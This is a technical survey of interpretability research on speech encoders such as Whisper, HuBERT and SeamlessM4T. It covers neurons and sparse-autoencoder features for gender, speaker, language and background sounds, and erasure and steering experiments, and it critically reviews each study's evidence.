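In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to phones, gender and pitch in MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes a spectrogram instead of a waveform. Each of its MLPs has 3,072 neurons. They counted a neuron as active on a frame if its absolute activation was among the largest 1% in the layer, so about 31 neurons in each layer are active on every frame.

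To find gender neurons, the researchers measured how often each neuron is active during each phone, separately for men's and women's speech. A neuron counts as responding to a phone if it is active on more than 1% of that phone's frames. N_m is the set of neurons that respond to at least 80% of phones in men's speech, and N_f is the equivalent set for women's speech. The male neurons are those in N_m but not in N_f, the female neurons are those in N_f but not in N_m, and the two groups together are the gender neurons. The 80% rule excludes neurons that respond to only one or two phones in a low voice.

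These rules are lenient. The 1% threshold equals the layer's average rate, so a neuron can pass by being slightly more active than average. A neuron that passes for 32 of the 39 phones in men's speech and 31 in women's counts as a male neuron. Some neurons on the list may therefore hardly distinguish men's speech from women's.

The pitch analysis used three ranges, with boundaries at about 129 and 180 Hz. In the first layer, the gender and pitch neurons overlap considerably, as expected, because a speaker's gender predicts their average pitch. Some gender neurons may therefore be responding to pitch rather than gender. Comparing men and women who speak at the same pitch would help to separate the two. Together, the neurons for phones, gender and pitch make up only a small part of the layer.

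Lin and colleagues then tested what the gender neurons do. They trained a copy of MelHuBERT to identify speakers, found its male and female neurons, and set the weights that carry those neurons' output to zero. The table gives the increase in identification errors, in percentage points:

| Neurons erased | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | +22.43 | +2.24 |
| Female | +4.10 | +18.58 |

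Erasing either gender's group of neurons mostly harms the identification of speakers of that gender, so the errors don't come from general damage to the network. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for identifying speakers. It doesn't show whether a speech recognizer would use them, because this copy of MelHuBERT was trained to identify speakers, not to transcribe speech.

### Speaker neurons found by clustering

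The same method works badly for individual speakers because a neuron counts for one speaker only if it doesn't also qualify for any other, and with hundreds of speakers almost no neurons would remain. In *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the labels with clusters. They used k-means to sort frames into three clusters by their activations in MelHuBERT's ninth layer, which roughly separated vowels from consonants. They also sorted whole recordings into two clusters by i-vector, a numerical summary of a voice that requires no speaker labels.

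The two voice clusters closely matched speaker gender. One was 97.23% male and the other 89.82% female. The method therefore finds a mixture of phonetic and gender neurons, and few of them are likely to be specific to one person.

To test their importance, the researchers deleted about 70% of the MLP neurons in a single step, protecting the ones they had found. They compared this with keeping the neurons that have the largest weights, and with protecting the property neurons from the 2024 method. The table gives the accuracy of speaker identification afterwards, for MelHuBERT and for wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised encoder:

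| Neurons kept | MelHuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.96% | 75.18% |
| Largest weights | 54.08% | 63.42% |
| Property neurons | 58.27% | 66.05% |
| Cluster neurons | 62.96% | 70.67% |

In MelHuBERT, protecting the cluster neurons from pruning prevents almost all of the loss. The phoneme recognition error rate is 9.11% with or without this protection. Protection also helps with a task that isn't about voices, raising accuracy at identifying the intent of spoken commands from 67.65% to 82.64%, which is higher than before any pruning.

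The advantage of protecting neurons for speaker identification also nearly disappeared when Lin and colleagues pruned MelHuBERT gradually, down to 512 neurons per layer. Accuracy was 52.66% with both the voice and phonetic neurons protected and 51.04% with neither protected. Protecting only the voice neurons gave 48.84%, and protecting only the phonetic ones gave 49.86%, both lower than with no protection. The two sets may be useful only together, or differences of this size may be mostly noise. Either way, the evidence for dedicated speaker neurons is weak.

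### Whether Whisper's last layer contains gender

One attempt to find gender features in Whisper failed. A hobbyist took men's and women's recordings from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection, and ran them through the SAE described earlier for the last encoder layer of Whisper tiny. He then picked the few features that differed most between the two groups. A classifier trained on these features recognized essentially none of the women. He concluded that the last layer may not encode gender in a separable form.

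Larger studies contradict this. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) also used Common Voice and Whisper's last encoder layer, and trained a separate linear probe for each position in the sequence. The probes easily distinguished men from women. In Whisper tiny itself, *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.7% with linear probes at the best layer.

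The choice of layer explains part of the conflict. Roll and colleagues found that gender was easiest to decode about 38% of the way through Whisper tiny's encoder, so the last layer is poorly suited to finding it. The dictionary is another likely cause. More features were active than the vector has coordinates, so the SAE could spread gender thinly over hundreds of features, and the classifier used only a few of them.

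The sample may matter most. If 80% of the recordings are of men, a classifier that labels everybody male will be right 80% of the time without recognizing any women. Attanasio and colleagues note that men are often overrepresented in speech datasets. The hobbyist doesn't report how many recordings he used for gender, but he used 25 for each of five accents. A linear probe on the original vectors, with equal numbers of men and women, would have been a better first test.

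He had more success with accents, where several features differed visibly between groups. This is also weak evidence, because with 1,152 features tested on 125 recordings, about 58 would pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance.

The layer where a speaker's gender or accent is easiest to read depends on the encoder. In the 12 Whisper models that Roll and colleagues tested, gender was easiest to read 34% of the way through the encoder on average, and accent 67%. In five other transformer encoders, the figures were 15% and 34%. These positions are imprecise. In Whisper large-v3, Roll and colleagues found the peak for gender at about 41% of the depth, while Glazer and colleagues found it at layer 25 of 32, or 78%. Accuracy at the two peaks was almost the same, 95.9% and 94.6%, so gender is probably about equally readable over a wide range of layers.

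The phoneme probing in the study by Roll and colleagues also seems to have gone wrong. The probes were right only 8% of the time in Whisper tiny, even though Reid could label that model's neurons with phonemes by ear. The phoneme labels may have been misaligned with the frames. This would not affect the gender results, because every frame of a recording has the same gender label.

### Few features to detect gender, thousands to remove it

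Aparin and colleagues had a better dictionary and much more data. They tested their SAEs on 5,000 audiobook clips labeled by gender, 5,000 clips of clean or noisy speech, 7,500 clips in five accents (American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish), and acted speech in five emotional styles. For each task they ranked the features by usefulness, rebuilt the encoder's activations from only the top k, and trained a new classifier on the result.

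Between 10 and 150 of the 6,144 features were enough for nearly full accuracy on gender and noise, while accent and emotion required between 500 and 3,000. But the researchers had to remove about 2,000 features, starting from the top of the ranking as in their vowel test, before the information was gone.

A simple model shows how a few features can be enough although thousands carry the information. Suppose that a feature's average for women differs from its average for men by d standard deviations. If the values follow bell curves and both genders are equally common, the best accuracy from this one feature is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in GELU. If n such features vary independently, their combined accuracy is

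Φ(d√n / 2)

With d = 0.1, one feature is right 52% of the time, but a thousand independent features combined are right 94% of the time. As with the vowels, a few excellent detectors could therefore coexist with many weak ones, such as vowel features that are slightly stronger in high voices. Real features are not independent, so the actual numbers will differ.

Aparin and colleagues don't report whether the speakers in their test recordings also appeared in the classifiers' training data. If they did, an accent classifier could have learned to recognize the Irish speakers in the dataset without learning what makes an accent Irish. Emotion classifiers did better on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, but the SAE was trained on the same collection of emotional speech, so the improvement may not carry over to other recordings.

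### Erasing gender from speech recognizers

A linear probe reads gender from a single direction in the activation vector. Removing that direction should therefore be much easier than removing 2,000 features. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, did this at every layer of two speech recognizers, built by fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on transcribed English. They used an existing method called LEACE:

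f(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction in which the averages for men and women then differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, the two averages are identical, and a linear probe trained on the same data does no better than guessing.

Gender information can survive this in a nonlinear form. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for women, and is +2 or −2 equally often for men. Both averages are 0, but the square of the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. A transformer block is nonlinear, so it can compute something similar. In the early layers, each block recovered almost all of the gender information that the researchers had erased from its input. The last two layers recovered none.

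The word error rates changed as follows:

| Recognizer | Recordings | Original | Gender erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| HuBERT | LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. That is accurate for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT makes 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. They didn't erase random directions for comparison, so we can't tell whether HuBERT uses gender or is more sensitive to any edit that affects every layer.

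They also probed ten evenly spaced frames of each recording separately. In the last four layers of both recognizers, the probes could detect the speaker's gender only in the first and last frames, which are often silent. Before fine-tuning, they could detect it in most other frames too, so learning to transcribe seems to have removed voice information from the frames that carry words. Attanasio and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Whisper, where gender was easiest to detect in the first few frames, harder while the person was talking, and easier again after they stopped. A search for speaker features in late layers should therefore include the silent frames.

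Speaker identity is harder to erase than gender. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, applied LEACE to HuBERT's eleventh layer. After they erased directions found using 40 speakers, a probe could still identify 40 other speakers. Finding the directions from 1,172 speakers helped only a little when they erased just 40 dimensions. Erasing more dimensions, up to 700, steadily removed more speaker information. Phones remained easy to recognize with up to 500 dimensions erased, so HuBERT keeps speaker and phone information largely separate. But speaker identity spans many dimensions, so a handful of sparse features is unlikely to capture it.

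Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested whether Whisper's transcripts depend on gender. They wanted to reduce errors for groups whose speech is transcribed less accurately. They took a direction that distinguishes two groups of speakers and added it to the activations of every frame at one layer, to move one group's activations towards the other's.

After an edit along a gender direction in Whisper medium, a probe at the next layer assigned 99.87% of recordings to the other gender, up from 5.52%. The share was still 96.53% at the last encoder layer, which feeds the decoder, but the word error rate fell by only 0.237 percentage points. In wav2vec 2.0, the effect of a similar edit on apparent gender was gone by the last layer, and the edit made the transcripts very slightly worse. The researchers selected 22 promising or informative settings for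 gender, age and accent from a larger search, and none reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 points.

Whisper's encoder thus seems to keep gender information that the transcript hardly depends on, at least judging by changes along a single direction. A study of 19 languages by Attanasio and colleagues hints at a closer connection. The more easily probes could read gender from Whisper, the better Whisper did on women's speech relative to men's (the correlation with the error gap was −0.65). But languages differ in many other ways, such as the amount of training data, and one of these could affect both.

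### A sparse autoencoder with separate routes for words and voice

In *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs to keep voices and words in different features, which ordinary SAE training does not encourage. They divided a dictionary of 5,120 features into two sets, which they call routes. The linguistic route is meant to hold the words, and the paralinguistic route everything else about the speech, such as the speaker's identity, emotion and pitch.

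In the fixed version, the linguistic route has 4,096 features, 240 of which are active per frame, and the paralinguistic route has 1,024, with 16 active. In the other version, called quota-freeze, the SAE learns which route each feature belongs to during the first 4,000 training steps. The program then freezes the assignment and sets each route's number of active features to match its average activity so far.

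Two kinds of extra training shape the routes. The first, task supervision, trains a small network to recognize phones from the linguistic route, and others to recognize the speaker, emotion and pitch from the paralinguistic route. This rewards each route for containing the information its tasks need, but does not penalize it for also containing information that belongs in the other route.

The second kind uses adversaries, which are networks that try to read the wrong information from each route. One tries to identify the speaker from the linguistic route, for example. The adversary adjusts its own weights to get better at this, but the training program reverses the sign of the gradient before passing it back to the SAE:

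gradient reaching the SAE = −γ × gradient from the adversary

The SAE therefore changes in whatever way makes the adversary worse, and γ sets how strongly.

An SAE can learn to defeat one adversary without removing the information, so Guta and colleagues trained new probes after the SAE was finished. These are the results on LibriSpeech for SPEAR, a large self-supervised speech encoder. There were 251 speakers, so chance accuracy is 0.4%.

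| SAE | Route | Phone error rate | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All features | 6.00% | 99.6% |
| Fixed, no adversaries | Linguistic | 4.49% | 99.8% |
| Fixed, no adversaries | Paralinguistic | 66.64% | 100.0% |
| Fixed, with adversaries | Linguistic | 10.02% | 6.2% |
| Fixed, with adversaries | Paralinguistic | 99.60% | 99.8% |
| Quota-freeze, no adversaries | Linguistic | 4.75% | 99.8% |
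| Quota-freeze, no adversaries | Paralinguistic | 12.36% | 100.0% |
| Quota-freeze, with adversaries | Linguistic | 8.94% | 0.6% |
| Quota-freeze, with adversaries | Paralinguistic | 80.26% | 99.8% |

All these SAEs are equally sparse, with 256 active features per frame, but only the ones with adversaries remove speaker information from the linguistic route. Without adversaries, the speaker can be identified from the linguistic route 99.8% of the time. Sparsity did not separate speaker from content, even when combined with task supervision.

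One reason may be that limiting the number of active features favors a single feature for the vowel "a" spoken in a low voice over separate features for the vowel and the voice. Likewise, the limit would favor a single feature for "b" over separate features for its articulatory parts.

The separation increases other errors. Adversaries roughly double the phone error rate in the linguistic route, and the routed SAEs reconstruct SPEAR's activations with about two and a half times the error of the ordinary SAE. The separation is also less complete for WavLM and on podcasts. For WavLM, speaker accuracy in the linguistic route was 0.8% with fixed routes but 14.8% with quota-freeze, even though quota-freeze had worked better for SPEAR. When the researchers trained and tested the SAEs for SPEAR on podcasts, with 700 speakers to choose from, the corresponding figures were 20.67% and 32.29%.

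Guta and colleagues also tested whether they could swap voices between recordings. In each of 250 pairs of recordings by different speakers, they stretched or compressed one recording (the donor) to match the length of the other (the recipient). They then replaced one route of the recipient with the donor's, decoded the result into a SPEAR vector for each frame, and applied phone and speaker classifiers trained only on unedited reconstructions.

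| Route replaced | Result | Fixed | Quota-freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralinguistic | Phones still match the recipient | 99.57% | 99.16% |
| Paralinguistic | Speaker identified as the donor | 98.00% | 97.20% |
| Linguistic | Phones match the donor | 99.10% | 98.84% |
| Linguistic | Speaker identified as the recipient | 96.00% | 96.80% |

The routes can thus be recombined, and the classifiers identify the words from one and the voice from the other. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because each route still works when paired with a route from a different recording. It doesn't prove that the linguistic route is free of speaker information, since a strong signal from the donor could mask a weak trace of the recipient's voice. Guta and colleagues did not repeat the swap without adversaries, which would have shown how much of its success depends on them. They also judged the result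 only with classifiers and did not turn it back into sound, whereas Wang and colleagues did so when they edited gender and accent in audio codecs.

The experiments did not include Whisper, whose text decoder would allow a more direct test. If its linguistic route contained everything the transcript needs, the decoder should produce the same text after the speaker's voice is replaced with the donor's. The adversaries also shape the dictionary to fit a division that the researchers chose in advance, so the results show that words and voices can be separated in these encoders' activations, but not that the encoders use separate features for them.

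## Language neurons and control of the output language

A multilingual recognizer can represent the language in two places. The encoder's vectors reflect the language being spoken, and the decoder's language token, one of the markers that precede the transcript, affects the language the model writes. The two normally agree, so researchers have to make them disagree to separate their effects.

### The language token

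The user can give Whisper a language token. Otherwise, the decoder assigns each language token a probability, and the decoding program picks the most likely one. The encoder never receives the token, so changing it affects only what the decoder does with the same encoder output vectors.

In Whisper's training data, the language token rarely differed from the language being spoken. Radford and colleagues ran one language detector on the audio and another on the transcript, and kept the pair as a transcription example only if the results matched. If they didn't match and the transcript was in English, they used the pair as an example of translation into English.

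Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gave Whisper English speech with the token for another language and the token for transcription. Whisper translated the speech into that language, although its training included no translation out of English. The translations scored 18.1 for German, 12.8 for Russian and 13.1 for French on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A system trained for the task scored 32.4, 20.0 and 23.1. Restricting the decoder to vocabulary typical of the target language improved Whisper's scores, but the method also worked without it.

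The task marker also affects the output language. Given a Chinese language token and the translation marker, Whisper still outputs English. According to *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* (2024), replacing the translation marker with the transcription marker raised the BLEU score for English speech from 1.0 to 10.3.

A wrong language token therefore ruins a transcript even if the encoder has processed the speech normally. On English utterances from a collection of Mandarin–English conversations, Whisper large had an error rate of 31.8% when it chose between the English and Mandarin tokens itself, and 93.1% when Peng and colleagues supplied the Mandarin token.

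### Reading the language from Whisper's encoder

In her reply to Neel Nanda about other layers, Reid mentioned that simple linear probes on the last two layers (2 and 3) of Whisper tiny suggested features such as "is French". She gave no accuracy figures and had not looked into it further.

Later probes support her remark. *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026) reports that a language probe reached F1 scores of at least 0.990 from the first layer of a 12-layer Whisper encoder onward. The probe only had to distinguish English medical speech from speech in one other language, so it may have relied partly on differences between the recordings.

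*Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) used a harder test, with 16 languages and new speakers. A probe at layer 22 of Whisper large-v3's encoder gave the correct language an average score of 0.99. Whisper's decoder gave the correct language token an average probability of 0.963 on 14 of these languages, so it uses most of the language information that the encoder provides. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences read in many languages. On the 82 FLEURS languages that are also in Whisper's training data, the best Whisper model identified the language correctly in only 80.3% of recordings. Many of those languages have much less training data.

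All these probes use the whole activation vector. No one appears to have published a search for single language neurons or sparse language features in Whisper's encoder, and the closest study of neurons is on a different model.

### Ranking neurons in SeamlessM4T

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, studied SeamlessM4T v2 Large, Meta's model for transcribing and translating speech and text. It has a speech encoder, a text encoder and a shared text decoder, each with 24 layers. They used 1,000 FLEURS sentences in each of five languages: German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese. They generated all the speech with a synthesizer in one voice, so that differences in speaker or microphone couldn't cause a neuron's activations to differ between languages.

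They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, for any coordinate of an activation inside an attention, feed-forward, normalization or convolution layer. For each neuron in the encoder, they averaged the activation over the whole recording. In the decoder, they averaged it over the positions up to a chosen step t. They then sorted the recordings by this average and calculated how close to the top a given language came. This measure is average precision:

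AP = (1/P) Σᵢ i / rᵢ

P is the number of recordings in the chosen language, and rᵢ is the place of the i-th of them in the sorted list. Suppose two of five recordings are German. If they come first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If they come last, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or 0.33. With many recordings split equally among five languages, a neuron that ignores language would score about 0.2. A very low score means the neuron is least active on the chosen language.

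The main results are for steps 1, 6 and 11. At step 1, the decoder is about to produce its first token, and by step 11 it can also use the ten tokens it has already produced.

The researchers identified *language-representation* neurons by ranking neurons on translation into English, where only the input language varies, and *language-control* neurons by ranking them on transcription, where the output language varies too. But the spoken and written languages always match in transcription, so a neuron could rank high by responding to either one. Translating English speech into the five languages would separate these two possibilities, and Nakai and colleagues suggest this for future work. The current evidence that these neurons control the output language comes from editing them.

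### Where the language neurons lie

In the speech encoder, the 1,000 representation neurons most selective for German are concentrated in layers 4 to 10. Some convolution layers contain more of them than expected, and the attention layers contain fewer. In the text encoder, such neurons are most common in the first layer, where the spelling already indicates the language.

At step 1, most of the decoder's representation neurons are in self-attention, which combines information from the decoder's own positions. By step 11, most are in cross-attention, which reads the encoder's output. Nakai and colleagues interpret this as a shift from processing driven by the encoder to processing driven by the text so far. If anything, the locations suggest the opposite, because the text so far is always English in this task, so the decoder has to get information about the spoken language from the encoder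 through cross-attention.

Few representation neurons serve both speech and text. Only 5% to 7% of the neurons found with one kind of input were also found with the other, compared with about 14% for randomly chosen neurons. In Qwen2-Audio, a language model whose speech encoder was initialized from Whisper's, the overlap was 45% to 47%. Those neurons are mostly in late feed-forward layers of the language model, so this result is weak evidence about Whisper's encoder.

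### Switching the language of the transcript

To change the output language, Nakai and colleagues held each of the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked control neurons for a target language at a median value from recorded activations. They measured the percentage of output tokens in the target's script, counting Chinese and Japanese characters as one group and Latin letters as the other. They also tested the same neurons on a task where the model only had to repeat written text.

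| Original language | Target language | Speech, step 1 | Speech, step 6 | Speech, step 11 | Text, step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Japanese | 0.0% | 60.9% | 83.3% | 22.9% |
| German | Chinese | 0.0% | 75.0% | 85.8% | 31.7% |
| French | Japanese | 0.0% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 26.0% |
| French | Chinese | 0.0% | 77.7% | 89.5% | 50.9% |
| Japanese | German | 0.1% | 89.3% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Japanese | French | 0.1% | 33.6% | 43.8% | 24.0% |
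| Chinese | German | 0.6% | 91.7% | 95.6% | 59.0% |
| Chinese | French | 0.6% | 51.4% | 71.6% | 31.2% |

The researchers ranked the neurons at the steps shown in the table. Editing random or middle-ranked neurons instead never put more than 0.7% of a speech transcript into the target script, so the effect is specific to the chosen neurons. The effect also arises in the decoder, at least for text, because repeating text doesn't involve the speech encoder.

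Neurons chosen at step 1 had almost no effect, although they were the ones that best distinguished the languages at that step. Being selective for a language is therefore not enough to control the output. But the researchers didn't report how selective these neurons were, and they didn't edit the representation neurons, which would have been a more direct test.

The script percentages overstate how well the steering worked. When Japanese recordings were steered towards French, 44% of the output was in Latin script, but a language identifier gave French a probability of only 14%. When French recordings were steered towards Japanese, 87% of the output was in Chinese or Japanese script, but the identifier gave Japanese only 40%. Such identifiers are unreliable on text that mixes languages, but the transcripts often did mix them. One German sentence became a mix of Chinese, German and the non-word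 "theart".

The edits also damage the content. Nakai and colleagues checked by hand 100 transcripts from edits between German and Chinese, apparently ten for each condition. With the step 11 neurons, half of the speech transcripts collapsed into repetition. Of the rest, 80% kept the meaning, so about four in ten avoided repetition and kept the meaning, compared with eight in ten when the researchers edited random neurons. In another example, the transcript of a Chinese sentence about police and protesters began correctly in French with the time, "onze heures vingt", but then repeated a phrase about Protestants waking up.

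Even transcripts that kept the meaning sometimes had the wrong grammar. In one Chinese output, the verb for "hear" came at the end, where German puts it. The neurons influence word choice more than sentence structure.

The method worked much less well on Qwen2-Audio. With the step 11 neurons, 26% of the output for German speech was in Chinese characters when the target was Chinese, but almost none was when the target was Japanese. For Chinese speech steered towards German, the method did worse than random neurons.

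### Editing the language in Whisper's encoder

Yanuka and colleagues tested whether the language information in Whisper's encoder affects the output. They averaged the encoder's vectors for each of the 16 languages. The 16 averages differ along 15 directions, out of 1,280 dimensions in Whisper large-v3. To move a recording in language A towards language B, they replaced the part of each vector that lies along those directions:

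h ← h − P h + P c_B

Here h is the vector for one frame, c_B is the average vector for language B, and P picks out the 15 directions, after an adjustment for how much vectors vary within each language. They made this edit on every frame that contained audio, in each of the last 11 blocks, and let Whisper choose the language token. The table gives the average changes over 14 languages:

| Edit | Probability of token A | Probability of token B | Confidence that the text is in B |
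|---|---|---|---|
| Towards B | −0.447 | +0.201 | +0.221 |
| Towards a third language | −0.449 | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| Towards the average of all 16 languages | −0.276 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| Along random directions | −0.013 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

The controls show that the edit does more than confuse the model. Moving a recording towards a third language reduces the probability of A just as much, but only an edit towards B makes B more likely. Whisper chose B for only 28% of the recordings edited towards it. For those, it wrote in B, sometimes translating the speech and sometimes spelling the sounds of A in B's script.

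The researchers then repeated the edit towards B but supplied the language token for A. The transcript stayed in A, and its character error rate rose by only 0.02. The encoder's language directions can therefore change the output language, but mainly by changing which language token the decoder chooses.

Recordings that switch languages halfway confirm that the encoder doesn't set the output language frame by frame. When Yanuka and colleagues joined clips in two languages, the probe still gave each half's own language an average score of 0.88. But Whisper chooses one language token for the whole segment, and in 218 of 286 recordings it wrote nothing for the half in the other language. Peng and colleagues had earlier found that supplying two language tokens in a row partly fixes this. On conversations from Singapore and Malaysia that mix Mandarin and English, it reduced Whisper large's error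 rate from 45.3% to 36.9%, although the model was never trained with two language tokens.

Editing one neuron or sparse feature may not be enough to change the output language, even though editing 15 directions worked. Yanuka and colleagues also edited two recognizers that output phonemes instead of words. In these models, a probe could identify the language well from only seven directions, but editing eight produced just 72% of the steering effect of editing all 15. Editing a single block never produced more than 75% of the effect of editing them all, which suggests that later blocks partly restore the original language. So a unit in one layer could identify French reliably and still have little effect when edited.

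Nobody appears to have changed Whisper's output language by editing single encoder neurons or sparse features. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) describes a method for text models that could be adapted. It compares SAE activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and selects the three features in each layer that differ most. FLEURS would provide matching sentences for Whisper, but the SAE would need training data in the target language, and Aparin and colleagues trained theirs without Chinese speech. Each edit should be tested twice, once with Whisper predicting the language token and once with the original token supplied. If the output language changes only when Whisper predicts the token, the features affect it by changing the token, as the 15 directions do.

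## Features for music, noise, silence and laughter

*Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) found that Whisper's encoder keeps detailed information about background sounds right up to the last layer, even though Whisper copes with noise unusually well. A recognizer has no obvious use for a sound that doesn't belong in the transcript, such as a dog barking behind the speaker, and researchers have often tried to make recognizers robust by training them to remove all trace of background noise.

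### Background sounds in Whisper's last layer

The researchers tested Whisper large on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes, such as sirens, coughing and keyboard typing. They kept Whisper's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier to name the sound from the encoder's vectors. The classifier was right 87.0% of the time using only the last layer, compared with 2% for guessing. It reached 90.2% using a weighted average of all the layers, compared with 82.2% for the largest HuBERT and 78.5% for a version of wav2vec 2.0 built to resist noise. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers of the other recognizers they tested, but stayed high in Whisper's.

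Gong and colleagues then mixed ESC-50 sounds into LibriSpeech readings, at between a hundredth and ten times the power of the speech. Whisper's word error rate rose less than those of the other recognizers. Across the 50 classes, sounds that the classifier recognized better tended to harm Whisper's transcripts less. Poorly recognized sounds were usually harmful, while easily recognized sounds could be harmful or harmless. The researchers conclude that Whisper first encodes the kind of noise and then takes it into account when transcribing the speech.

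A simpler explanation for the correlation may be that a sound very unlike speech, such as a ticking clock, is easy both to classify and to ignore, even if Whisper never uses the classification to ignore it. The classifier also processed the sounds without any speech, so its accuracy doesn't show what information about them the encoder keeps when somebody is talking. Erasing the directions that distinguish the 50 classes, as Krishnan and colleagues did with gender, would be a direct test. If Whisper relies on identifying the noise, this should worsen its transcripts of noisy speech but hardly change those of clean speech.

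Some evidence also comes from AudioSet, whose clips often combine speech with other sounds. Gong and colleagues' best classifier, which used all 32 encoder layers and their changes over time, had a mean average precision of 42.1 (out of 100). AST, which was trained for this task, scored 45.9. A linear classifier on the last layer's average vector scored only 20.3, so the last layer is much less useful for this harder task than for ESC-50.

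Glazer and colleagues trained probes to separate the "clean" and "other" parts of LibriSpeech, and reached 90.0% at layer 27 of Whisper large-v3's encoder. They describe this as detecting noise. But LibriSpeech's creators sorted speakers into these parts by how accurately an earlier recognizer had transcribed them, so the probe may also have detected accents or unclear speech.

### How much information Whisper keeps

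Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, compared Whisper with audio codecs, which have to preserve the sound in order to rebuild it. These are the accuracies of linear probes on two sizes of Whisper and on EnCodec:

| Task | Whisper small | Whisper tiny | EnCodec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal sounds, such as laughs and coughs | 88% | 83% | 55% |
| ESC-50 sounds in five broad groups | 89% | 79% | 53% |
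| City sounds | 90% | 86% | 70% |
| Music genres | 84% | 82% | 66% |
| Places, such as parks and trams | 59% | 58% | 59% |

Whisper tiny's encoder is about the same size as EnCodec's, so its lead doesn't come from having more parameters. But the probes may favor Whisper because its vectors have at least three times as many coordinates and because a linear probe can't read information that a codec stores nonlinearly.

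*Whisper-AuT* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score on ESC-50. A linear probe trained on Whisper large-v3's average vectors got only 54.5%, compared with 87.0% in *Whisper-AT*. Silent padding could explain much of the gap. An ESC-50 recording fills only five of Whisper's 30 seconds, so an average over the whole segment would come mostly from silence. *Whisper-AT* describes using only as many frames as the clip needs, but *Whisper-AuT* doesn't mention removing the padding. The music recordings in *Whisper-AuT* last 30 seconds and need no padding, and the result on those, 81.0%, is close to that of Jo and colleagues.

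Even without this problem, Whisper isn't the best encoder for such sounds. *BEST-RQ-2* (2026), a study of an encoder trained only on AudioSet, compares that encoder with Whisper on 21 datasets. Whisper had a higher average score for speech (0.73 versus 0.51), but lower averages for environmental sounds (0.29 versus 0.41) and music (0.44 versus 0.58).

Keeping information about non-speech sounds could help Whisper during training. It had to predict the no-speech marker for some segments, which requires telling speech from other sounds. Aparin and colleagues also point out that silence, noise and music in the training data may have been paired with arbitrary text, which they see as the cause of the text Whisper produces when nobody is speaking. If a certain kind of music was often paired with the same text, recognizing the music would have helped Whisper predict that text.

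### A dictionary trained on sound effects

Sadov wanted to find individual features behind the result in *Whisper-AT*. He trained a TopK SAE on AudioSet, using the residual stream after block 16 of the original Whisper large, about halfway through its encoder. He then searched ESC-50 for the recordings that activated each feature most. Sadov lists 11 features, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Sounds that activate individual features |
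|---|---|
| One kind of sound | Laughter; keyboard clacking; full-spectrum noise, especially outdoors |
| Several kinds | Sirens, animal cries and infant cries; bleating, laughter and bird calls; coughing and infant cries; coughing, laughter and sneezing; bells, buzzing and honking; bird and insect calls |
| Silence | A pause after a repeated sound; silence before a sound |

Most of the mixed features respond to sounds that are acoustically similar. A siren and a crying baby both produce a loud tone that slides in pitch, and coughs, laughs and sneezes are all bursts of air from the mouth. Whether such a feature counts as polysemantic depends on the labels, as with the feature for "p" and "b". The labels in ESC-50 describe the source of a sound, but a feature could respond to a property that several sources share.

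The clean features could be broader than they look. ESC-50 has no typewriters, for example, so a search of its recordings can't show whether the keyboard feature also responds to them. Sadov usually looked for features by uploading a clip, noting which ones were most active and checking whether other clips fitted the pattern. This finds meaningful features efficiently but doesn't measure what share of the dictionary is meaningful. Laughter appears in the descriptions of three of the 11 features, so deleting the "laughter" feature alone would probably leave much of the information about laughter in place.

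### Silence before and after a sound

A feature for "silence before a sound" can't depend only on the audio in its own frame, since silent frames are much alike. The encoder must also use information from later frames, which its attention layers can bring in.

Sadov found similar features in a dictionary trained on Whisper large-v3's activations for speech. One was active in the silence before speech, another at the start of speech after silence, and a third in pauses where a transcript would have a comma. The third is a counterpart of neuron 1110 in Whisper tiny. A fourth feature was active on noise at the start of a recording. The positional encodings give the first frames a recognizable pattern, so this feature may respond to the noise, to its position, or only to the two together. Moving the noise to the middle of the recording would help separate these possibilities.

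### Sorting features into speech, music and other sounds

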